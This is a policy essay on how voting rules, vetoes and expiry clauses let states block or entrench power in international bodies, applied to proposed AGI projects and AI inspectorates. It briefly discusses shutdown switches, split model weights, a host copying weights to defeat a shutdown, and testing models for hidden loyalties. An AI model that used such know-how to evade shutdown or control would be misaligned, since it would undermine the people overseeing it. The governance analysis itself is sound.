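Vetoes could also make the ban less effective over time. As methods improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs gradually permits more dangerous systems. If lowering the limit required the Council's approval, a single member could block the change. A member accused of cheating could also block a finding against itself if it had a veto. The drafters could reduce these risks by letting the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless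 the Council agreed to stop it, and by denying members a veto in cases about their own conduct.

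## What the cases show about membership, dissent and voting rules

The table lists who acted in each case, what they relied on and whether anyone undid the result.

| Body and date | Who acted | Rule or lever | Effect | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva weapons convention, 2026 | Russia; the United States and Israel also opposed an early treaty | Consensus | No mandate to negotiate a binding treaty | Not yet |
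| UN General Assembly, 2026 | United States and Paraguay | Majority vote | None, since the AI panel went ahead | Nothing to reverse |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel | Threat not to sign | Direct rules for companies became optional | No |
| European AI standards committee | Large companies | Drafting, seats in national delegations | Influence on texts, but not the standard they wanted | Partly, after experts objected |
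| WAICO and Pax Silica | China; United States | Unclear | None shown so far | Nothing to reverse |
| Gulf Cooperation Council, 2011 | Saudi Arabia and its partners | Mutual defence commitment | Troops supported Bahrain's king | No |
| Collective Security Treaty Organization, 2022 | Russia and the other members | Consensus | Troops supported Kazakhstan's president | No, but the troops soon left |
| UN Security Council, 2017 | Russia | Veto on renewal | Syria investigation closed | Largely, by a two-thirds vote at the OPCW |
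| UN Security Council, 2024 | Russia | Veto on renewal | North Korea panel closed | Partly, by eleven governments outside the UN |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008 | United States and other supporters of the deal | Consensus, after pressure on objectors | Exemption for India | No |
| European Union, from 2017 | Hungary and Poland | Unanimity | No suspension of voting rights | Partly, by withholding money from Hungary |
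| Intelsat, 1964 | United States | Weighted votes and a veto | American control | Yes, by a new agreement in 1973 |

The table can't give a success rate, because failed attempts to capture an institution leave less of a record than successful ones. It does show that blocking seldom required a coalition. Russia cast the decisive vetoes alone, and nobody has shown that it coordinated with the other opponents in Geneva. The clearest evidence of coordination comes from Hungary and Poland, which promised to protect each other, and from the states that opposed the OPCW decision and lost.

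When other governments recovered some of what they had lost to a blocker, they did so by deciding under a different rule rather than by persuading the blocker.

### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

Posner and Sykes argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that every major voting system is unsatisfactory, because it is hard to allow efficient decisions and also protect each member's legitimate interests. They call the time and concessions needed to assemble enough votes "decision costs", and the losses a member suffers when it is outvoted "exploitation costs". If a proposal needs k votes, a member's total cost is D(k) + E(k), where decision costs, D, rise with k and exploitation costs, E, fall. The best k for that member is the point where requiring one more vote would raise decision costs by as much as it lowered exploitation costs.

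Members will disagree about where that point is. A state that expects to be in the majority has little to fear from a low threshold, while one that expects to be outvoted wants unanimity. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that states in the voting minority favour consensus whether or not they are major powers. On this account, the United States would prefer consensus in the General Assembly, where it has one of 193 votes, and its partners would prefer it in an AGI project where the United States holds most of the votes.

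International organisations have not settled on a single voting rule. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that about 45% of organisations in the decades after 1945 used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The overview is informal and relies partly on conversations with language models, but these figures come from a published dataset of 266 organisations. In that dataset, small bodies and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. An AI body that included rival military powers would probably face demands for unanimity too.

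Another reason to require unanimity is that decisions can be hard to enforce. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* presents a model in which nobody can force a country to follow a collective decision. Unanimity is often the best rule in that model because outvoted countries may ignore the result. This fits the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, which passed easily but were not binding. The EU, by contrast, could enforce a majority decision against Hungary because it controlled money that Hungary wanted.

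Weighted voting makes it easier to recruit powerful states, but the threshold matters as much as the weights. If a decision needs a share q of the votes, a member with more than 1 − q can block it alone, and a member with at least q can pass it alone. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, requires 85% of the votes to amend its articles, so any member with more than 15% has a veto. Only the United States has that much.

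ITER, a fusion research project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, combines weighted votes with unanimity. The EU has 45% of the votes and the next largest member has about 10%. But decisions on the budget, the director and the admission of new members must be unanimous, so the EU can't make them alone. ITER shows that rivals will sometimes build a technology together on such terms, though fusion power gives its owners no obvious means of overpowering others.

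Weak states can also protect themselves by keeping the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that used majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance against later exploitation. An exit clause gives little protection to a member that would lose its only source of chips or advanced models by leaving.

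### Why unanimity is hard among 128 states

If each of the 128 parties to the Geneva weapons convention independently accepts a text with probability 0.99, the text reaches consensus about 28% of the time (0.99<sup>128</sup>). At the same rate, the figure would be 95% for five states, 63% for the Council of Europe's 46 members and 14% for the UN's 193. If each of the 128 parties had a 10% chance of objecting, a text would reach consensus about once in 700,000 attempts, but it would almost always pass under a two-thirds rule.

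The 28% estimate is too low if allies decide together, or if a government that dislikes a text keeps quiet to avoid taking the blame alone. If the 128 states formed eight blocs of 16 that always acted together, the text would need only eight independent acceptances and would pass 92% of the time. If all 128 acted as one, it would pass 99% of the time. A state may also object because its rival approves, which would make passage less likely, but allies acting together are probably more common in a large conference.

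The calculation is also too optimistic because it gives every state the same small chance of objecting. Real proposals often threaten a few states a great deal and most states hardly at all. If 127 states are certain to accept and one is certain to refuse, the average chance of acceptance is still above 99%, but the text never passes. The last night in Geneva was much more like this, because one government was determined to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate.

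Delegates can also rewrite a text until the objections stop, so a demanding voting rule often produces a weak agreement instead of none. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) says any deal under the weapons convention is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator. A count of adopted texts would therefore understate the drawbacks of requiring consensus.

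### What happens when members do not agree

A consensus rule protects the default, which is whatever happens if members reach no decision, so the same objection can have opposite effects in bodies with different defaults.

| Default | Effect of one objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | Stops new oversight | Autonomous weapons |
| An existing restriction continues | Keeps the restriction | Nuclear exports to India, had the objectors held out |
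| A mandate lapses | Ends existing oversight | North Korea panel, through a veto |
| A majority vote follows | Delays the decision | UN declaration on pandemics |

Consensus rules also let a minority block abusive proposals. Saudi Arabia could not use the Gulf Cooperation Council against Qatar while Kuwait and Oman stayed neutral. Abolishing consensus to get inspections through could therefore also let a majority pass abusive measures.

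Overseers are at greater risk when their mandate expires unless renewed, and the talks on the North Korea panel show that such a mandate can weaken them even before any member casts a veto. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) reports that the United States circulated drafts under a "silence" procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected twice. China wanted to drop the panel's midterm report and require the sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before the Council received them.

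The United States rejected those demands but made other concessions. Its final draft kept the midterm report but made it confidential, let the committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and included a statement that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions. Malta's representative said most members had supported a simple renewal (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel*). Russia still vetoed the draft, which would have preserved the panel with less publicity for its work.

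The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years, so past votes gave little warning of this. Council members' interests changed once the experts began reporting on violations by Russia. An AI inspectorate might likewise be renewed without opposition until it investigated a member that could end its mandate.

Russia also proposed that the sanctions themselves should expire every year unless the Council renewed them. Any permanent member could then have ended the sanctions alone by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did with the panel. China replied to critics of the veto that sanctions should not be "set in stone". It had a point, because when sanctions have no expiry date, a single veto can also keep them in force after they have stopped being useful.

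When members can fall back on a majority vote, they behave differently even before anyone votes. Lockwood Payton notes that the General Assembly adopts roughly three quarters of its resolutions without a vote, although its members disagree about a great deal. A state that expects to lose a vote gains little by demanding it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may formally vote by majority but in practice use consensus, so an objector there has much more power.

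The UN conference that negotiated the law of the sea chose a procedure in between. In 1974 its members agreed to seek consensus first and to vote on substance only after a two-thirds majority had declared that all efforts to reach consensus had failed. This meant holding one vote before another, but no single state could block a decision.

### Large bodies and small clubs

A universal body has a better claim to legitimacy than a club because everyone it affects has a government among its members. But one vote per state represents people very unequally. At the UN's founding conference in 1945, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the great powers' veto partly on this ground, saying that equal votes would give one citizen of Iceland as much voting power as 1,120 Americans. Lockwood Payton answers that Romulo's reasoning would also have entitled India, Indonesia and Brazil to more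 voting power than Britain or France.

In a survey that Forethought summarises, people who work in international organisations rated regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones and better at solving problems, so they did not simply equate wide membership with legitimacy. They also thought that consensus rules made problem-solving worse. However, insiders may rate their own organisations too generously, and the survey could not measure how the people these bodies excluded saw them.

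*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, observes that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often set policy faster because their members already agree on many things. That agreement also makes a club easier to capture because there may be no member with a reason to object on behalf of people without a seat, as in the CSTO's mission to Kazakhstan.

Composition therefore matters more than size. Suppose the leader of a club proposes to abuse it, and any one member can stop this by objecting. One independent member with a 30% chance of objecting protects outsiders better than ten dependent members with a 1% chance each, who together would stop the abuse about 10% of the time. Matching the independent member would take 36 dependent ones. These numbers are invented and again assume that members decide separately. If the dependent members all followed the leader, adding more of them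 would not help.

The United States brought Japan, Canada and Australia into Intelsat as a counterweight to Europe. The eleven governments that now monitor sanctions on North Korea have no such counterweight among them, so if they wrongly accuse a country, none of them is likely to defend it.

A member can also be independent of the leader on one subject but not on another. A country whose companies compete with the leader's has a reason to oppose unfair contracts within the club. But that country also gains if the club keeps outsiders from catching up, so it may be as unwilling to object to that as the leader's closest ally.

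Early members can also write procedures that later ones struggle to change. The first states to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention will be able to do this. In the same way, only states that have joined the High Seas Treaty by 12 December 2026 can take part as parties in its first conference, which opens on 11 January 2027, according to an allAfrica article by Willima and colleagues (2026). Those states will set up the secretariat, decide how it relates to the UN and settle how the subsidiary bodies work. When the article appeared, 32 African states had not joined.

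### The right to object and the means to use it

Under the WTO's consensus rule, silence and absence both count as consent. A government with only two diplomats therefore cannot use its formal veto in at least three of five simultaneous meetings.

Larger states can add to this problem by settling the text in private. Willima and colleagues point to the WTO's "Green Room" meetings, where a few major economies negotiate a text and then present it to everyone else. At Seattle in 1999, African ministers protested and refused to join the consensus. The talks collapsed, partly because of their refusal and partly because the largest traders were divided over agriculture. The ministers acted as a group and in public, which the last objectors in the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not do after China withdrew its support.

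Members of a body that votes must also count how many allies they need. African states are 22 of the High Seas Treaty's 104 parties. If every party voted, it would take 27 votes to block a decision that needs a three-quarters majority, so the African states would need five partners. It would take 35 votes to block one that needs two thirds, so they would need 13.

Parties to that treaty will choose the host of its secretariat by secret ballot if they can't reach consensus. In a secret ballot, a bidder that offers a government aid for its vote can't check how that government voted. Consensus gives a small state more formal power, since it can block a proposal alone, but it has to object openly and face the consequences. Its vote counts for much less in a secret ballot, but it can vote with less fear. The six governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had the formal power to stop the exemption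 for India, but no way to use it without consequences they were unwilling to accept.

### Blocking and entrenching

A state can block oversight with one vote in a body whose default outcome suits it and whose work the other members cannot easily move elsewhere. Russia had both advantages in Geneva. On Syria, the Security Council's default also favoured Russia, but other states could move the investigation to the OPCW.

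A coalition that wants to entrench its power has to pass a decision, stop others from repealing it and keep outsiders from building a substitute. It therefore needs to control something outsiders cannot replace. The United States had such control at Intelsat while it was the only Western country that could launch satellites into geostationary orbit. Its 61% of the votes would have mattered much less if the Europeans had been able to launch a rival system in 1964.

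A coalition can draw power from an institution that outsiders cannot replace, as well as from technology. The five permanent members of the Security Council have kept their veto for 80 years partly because states have no other body with nearly universal membership and the power to bind them. An AI organisation founded by a few governments would lack that standing at first, so it would have to rely on chips, models or money. Open-weight models would give it the least control, since users keep their copies.

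A state that already leads in frontier AI could entrench its power merely by blocking limits while its lead grows. In Geneva, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can return in 2028 with the same votes, although armies will have deployed more of these weapons by then. A two-year delay in overseeing frontier AI could harm other governments more if, by the end of it, the leading state no longer needed their markets, equipment or researchers.

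## Proposed safeguards and how they hold up

People who worry about entrenchment want an AI body to be open to newcomers, with powers that are easy to end and hard for one state to seize, while those who worry about blocking want oversight to continue even when a powerful member objects. Many proposals try to address both problems, but a rule that helps with one can make the other worse.

### Open membership

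Outsiders are safer if they have a right to join on published conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes letting a country import advanced chips once an international agency has certified its AI regulation. A government that knows the test can prepare for it, and members will find it harder to refuse a country merely because it is a commercial rival.

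Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a candidate that is willing to invest and follow the rules can join unless members vote to exclude it. Forethought lists exclusion among the major decisions that need two thirds of the votes, so this rule protects applicants only as long as the United States cannot reach two thirds alone.

The right to join a body also doesn't guarantee a say in its rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban that aims for worldwide membership but starts with an Executive Council of two, the United States and China. The council is small so that few parties have to agree on changes and the rules can keep up with the technology. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips together (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A small country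 would therefore have to join to use AI on any scale, but would have little influence over the terms.

Members can also publish a condition that one applicant cannot meet, as India found at the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An independent panel with a deadline for judging applications would prevent delay, but it could not correct a condition written to keep an applicant out.

### Expiry dates and double majorities

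Forethought wants any AGI project to begin under temporary rules because people will know more about how to govern AGI once they have it, and can use AI to help design better rules (Forethought's note on world government). MacAskill's draft treaty therefore sets a deadline for permanent terms of five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. The draft doesn't say who appoints the committee, so a member that liked the temporary terms could push for experts with a very demanding standard for AGI, to delay the permanent terms until 2045.

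The draft also doesn't say what happens if members miss the deadline. At Intelsat, the old terms continued. If the treaty expired instead, members would have a strong reason to negotiate, but half the computing capacity would still be in the United States. An expiry clause needs to specify who gets the models and the hardware.

Double majorities, which require both enough votes and enough members, stop the largest investor from deciding alone. MacAskill's version counts only founders in the member test, so the United States could not weaken it by recruiting friendly states later, but this also means that later members never count towards that test. The double requirement also makes decisions easier to block, including decisions to enforce the rules against a founder.

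### Promises to outsiders

MacAskill reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, and would divide half of it equally among them and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would get roughly 0.076% of the project's total equity. For every $1 trillion the project paid out, that country would receive about $760 million, or around $9 per person. That would help a poor country, but it is hardly enough to persuade a worried government to give up its own AI programme.

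The project would also decide who was in good standing, so outsiders would be better off with benefits they already held, such as a working copy of an older model. Members could not take the copy back, even from a government that turned out to be reckless.

### Split model weights and kill switches

MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founders. One standard way to do this is to split the decryption key into nine shares, any six of which can rebuild it. The founders encode the key as the value at zero of a polynomial of degree five, and each government receives one other point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, and therefore the key, but five are consistent with every possible key.

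This protects a stored file, but chips need the weights in usable form to run the model. Some hardware can keep data encrypted during use, though a government that held the building would have time to attack it. The company that trained the model might also have kept a copy. MacAskill proposes the split only if it is technically feasible. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Here that help would probably come from the American government, which is the state the others want to guard against.

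The host could also copy the weights before anyone used the kill switches. If the weights took up 10 terabytes, copying them over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes, probably less time than several heads of government would need to confer. Shutting down the project's data centres afterwards would leave the copy intact, and the host could run it on chips belonging to American cloud companies. Letting any one leader use the switches alone would make a shutdown faster, but it would also give every founder a veto over the whole project.

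A better switch would stop the chips by default unless the other founders issued a new authorisation every few days. A host that seized the chips would then have only a short time to use them or defeat the switch. Engineers would first have to make the switch resistant to tampering. While such mechanisms are being developed, Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

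So a host state probably could seize or copy the model first. The allies' best protection may be that half of the computing capacity is outside the United States. Unlocking the model takes six shares, and the other eight founders would have more than that, so they could keep running it, though they would face an opponent with more chips.

### The appeals crisis at the World Trade Organization

The WTO has one of the strongest rules against blocking of any international body, and the United States got around it. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Since then, a ruling has stood unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case.

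WTO members also reversed the default for starting a case. Under the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, they must set up a panel to hear a complaint by the second meeting that considers it, unless they all agree not to. If the two sides can't agree on the panelists within 20 days, either side can ask the director-general to choose them.

World Trade Organization members appoint appeal judges by consensus, with no fallback if they disagree, so one objection leaves a seat empty. The United States blocked new appointments as judges' terms ran out, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, which is known as appealing "into the void".

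The two rules produced opposite results at the same WTO meeting on 24 November 2026. Brazil requested a panel on American tariffs, and the United States objected, which delays the panel only until Brazil's second request. Colombia then proposed filling the judges' vacancies on behalf of 132 of the 166 members. An American objection was enough to stop this proposal, the 102nd of its kind, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

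American officials say the judges broke the rules first by creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint has some force because members had no easy way to correct the judges. Rejecting a ruling required the winner's consent, and members never used their power to adopt binding interpretations of the treaties, as *Arrested norm development* points out. The drafters made rulings so hard to overturn that blocking appointments may have become the best way for a powerful loser to resist.

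The majority has considered ways to act without the United States' consent. Third World Network, which campaigns on development issues, wants members to issue an interpretation of the clause on filling vacancies. This would need the support of three quarters of the members, or 125, and 132 already support new appointments. But members may not use interpretations to get around the rules on amendment, and changing the consensus rule requires every member's acceptance, according to the South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). The United States would surely argue that the interpretation changed the consensus rule without that acceptance. The other members may also fear that the United States would leave the WTO.

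The damage so far is serious but limited. The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the past year. Many other governments chose not to appeal so that rulings could take effect. WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped working, but concedes that reform is too slow (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)).

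Some WTO members have built a substitute, the MPIA, under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. Members have been able to join since 2020, and Barbados was the 60th to do so, according to Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan and Britain, but not the United States or India. In *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, Lari-Williams (2026) notes that ministers reduced dispute reform to a "footnote" at their March conference and looks to the MPIA for signs of what comes next.

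An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way if its findings took effect automatically but one government could stop members from appointing inspectors. The founders would have to protect every step the inspectorate's work depends on. They could, for example, let inspectors stay in office until members replaced them, or have an independent official fill any post still vacant after a deadline. They would also need a workable way to overrule a bad finding, such as a two-thirds vote, so that a member with a real grievance had an alternative to sabotaging the inspectorate.

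### Votes, money and published objections

States that expect to be investigated will resist a mandate that continues by default, so founders have to adopt it before members know who the first suspect will be.

Members can also agree to vote when consensus fails. WTO members have this right under *Article IX Decision-Making* but rarely use it, and it does not cover appointing appeal judges, because the dispute rules require consensus for that. An automatic vote after, say, 90 days would be more credible, since no government would have to break with custom by calling for it. A powerful state could still ignore a vote it lost under any such rule.

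An inspectorate also needs funding that those it inspects can't withhold. On 1 December 2026, the United States threatened to stop funding the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) unless it cancelled the appointment of a new inspector general. The United States pays 22% of the FAO's regular budget, according to The Straits Times' *US threatens to withhold funding from UN food agency over disputed appointment*. The inspector general's seven-year contract protects the person in the post, but it doesn't secure the FAO's budget.

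This is not a clear case of obstruction, because Britain, Germany and other members also criticised the appointment, and diplomats said the organisation's chief had ignored requests to involve a member of its finance committee. Inspectors need independence from the management they examine as well as from governments. A reserve would at least give them time in such a dispute. If a member that funds 22% of the budget stopped paying, a reserve of two thirds of one year's budget would cover the gap for three years.

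Publishing each objection with its reasons would make it harder for governments to hide behind one another, as some may have done in Geneva. The WTO already requires members that object to a panel's report to give written reasons at least 10 days before the meeting that considers it. But publicity deters only governments that care how they look, and the United States has openly defended its position on the WTO's judges for years. Publishing objections can also expose a small state to pressure from the leading member.

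### Letting privileges expire while inspection continues

Expiry dates bring the two aims into direct conflict. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and e-books, but they had to keep renewing the promise. In March 2026 they failed to agree, and it lapsed. Developing countries that want the revenue are free to charge duties again, as an expiry date is meant to allow. Supporters of the promise lost a rule they considered useful because others would not renew it, and 60 members had agreed to a permanent version among themselves by May.

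An AI treaty could reduce the conflict by setting a different default for each function. The table gives one possible division.

| Function | If members do not agree |
|---|---|
| Founders' extra votes and exclusive rights | End on a fixed date |
| Limits that bind every member equally | Continue |
| Inspection and public reporting | Continue until two thirds vote to end them |
| Inspectors' posts | Holders stay until members replace them |
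| Models and data centres | Go to owners named in the treaty |

The Security Council did nearly the reverse with North Korea, where the sanctions continued and the monitoring lapsed. MacAskill's draft doesn't make this division either. The closest design is a proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence. Its central institution would start with control of most frontier computing, return much of it to member states as conditions became more stable, and then mainly monitor. The proposal sets no date for this change, so the institution could delay it by continuing to find that conditions were not yet stable enough.

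Even with a clear division, if a project's exclusive right to train the largest models ended while members were still arguing, rivals could begin to race and inspectors could only report it. Members could prevent this by replacing the exclusive right with a limit on everyone, including the founders.

### Bargaining by middle powers

Countries without frontier AI companies can try to win these protections before they join. MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States. Forming the coalition first gives its members more leverage. Suppose the United States needs two of four suppliers. If they negotiate separately, each will accept poor terms because it knows the United States can replace it. If all four agree to sign only together, the United States can't replace any of them. Real suppliers are not equally replaceable, and the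 Netherlands has considerable leverage on its own because of ASML.

Such a group could also buy as many chips as possible, if the United States did not block the sale, and promise to use them only in an international project. A middle power could also build data centres for AI companies that lack capacity, in return for access to frontier models, which a guest on 80,000 Hours calls "compute-for-access". Physical control of the data centres would give the host leverage, but only as long as the shortage of capacity lasted, and the company could stop supplying new models.

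The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal. A middle power has to get its protections into the treaty itself, since MacAskill's summary includes a founders' test that his draft omits.

### Shared off-switches and the threat of force

The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal relies less on voting rules. It extends mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival dominance. Under the proposal, a central institution would concentrate frontier computing at a few monitored sites, and two separate systems would enforce the rules.

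The institution would run the first enforcement system. It could cut off a country's access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power, with heavier penalties needing more votes. Member states would run the second system, so that it would still work if someone captured the institution. About 30% of members, acting together, could switch off the chips. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centres, which members would build far from cities for this reason.

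The switches are a better defense than MacAskill's plan against a host that seizes hardware, although neither switches nor missiles would destroy a copy hidden elsewhere. Any 12 members of a 40-member body could trigger the switches, so a coalition would need at least 29 members to go along with an abuse. Any 12 could also threaten to cut everyone off to extract concessions, much as Hungary has used its EU vetoes to win them. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, which would reduce this danger but would also protect small states less.

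The threat of attack is the weakest part. Only states with suitable missiles or cyber forces could carry it out, so smaller members would depend on them. One example in the proposal is Ukraine, which has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already at war, and a French strike on American data centres would start one. Under the proposal, sanctions and cyberattacks would come first, and it includes a caveat that the whole approach might do more harm than good. A coalition with the strongest forces could also call any outsider's project a threat and use deterrence to entrench its own lead.

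### The case for several competing projects

If several projects developed AGI separately, nobody could control all of it by capturing one board. Rivals could test each other's models for hidden loyalties, and employees who saw an abuse could leave for a competitor.

Whether five separate projects are safer than one depends on how closely matched they are. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance that someone captures it to seize power. If rivals are strong enough that a usurper must capture all five, the risk is 1 in 100,000. If capturing any one is enough, because it can pull ahead before the others respond, the risk is 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. Having more projects also raises the risk of an accident. If each has an independent 3% chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one among the five is 14%.

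Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A six-month lead matters little if progress is gradual, but it could be decisive if AI begins to automate AI research. Each project would also face pressure to cut safety work to avoid falling behind, which is the main argument for merging them.

Governments could instead keep the AI projects separate and have a common inspectorate examine them all, as Belfield's division between builders and inspectors would allow. A coalition would gain much less by capturing an inspectorate that owned no models, though the governments it inspected would still have reasons not to fill its posts or pay its bills.
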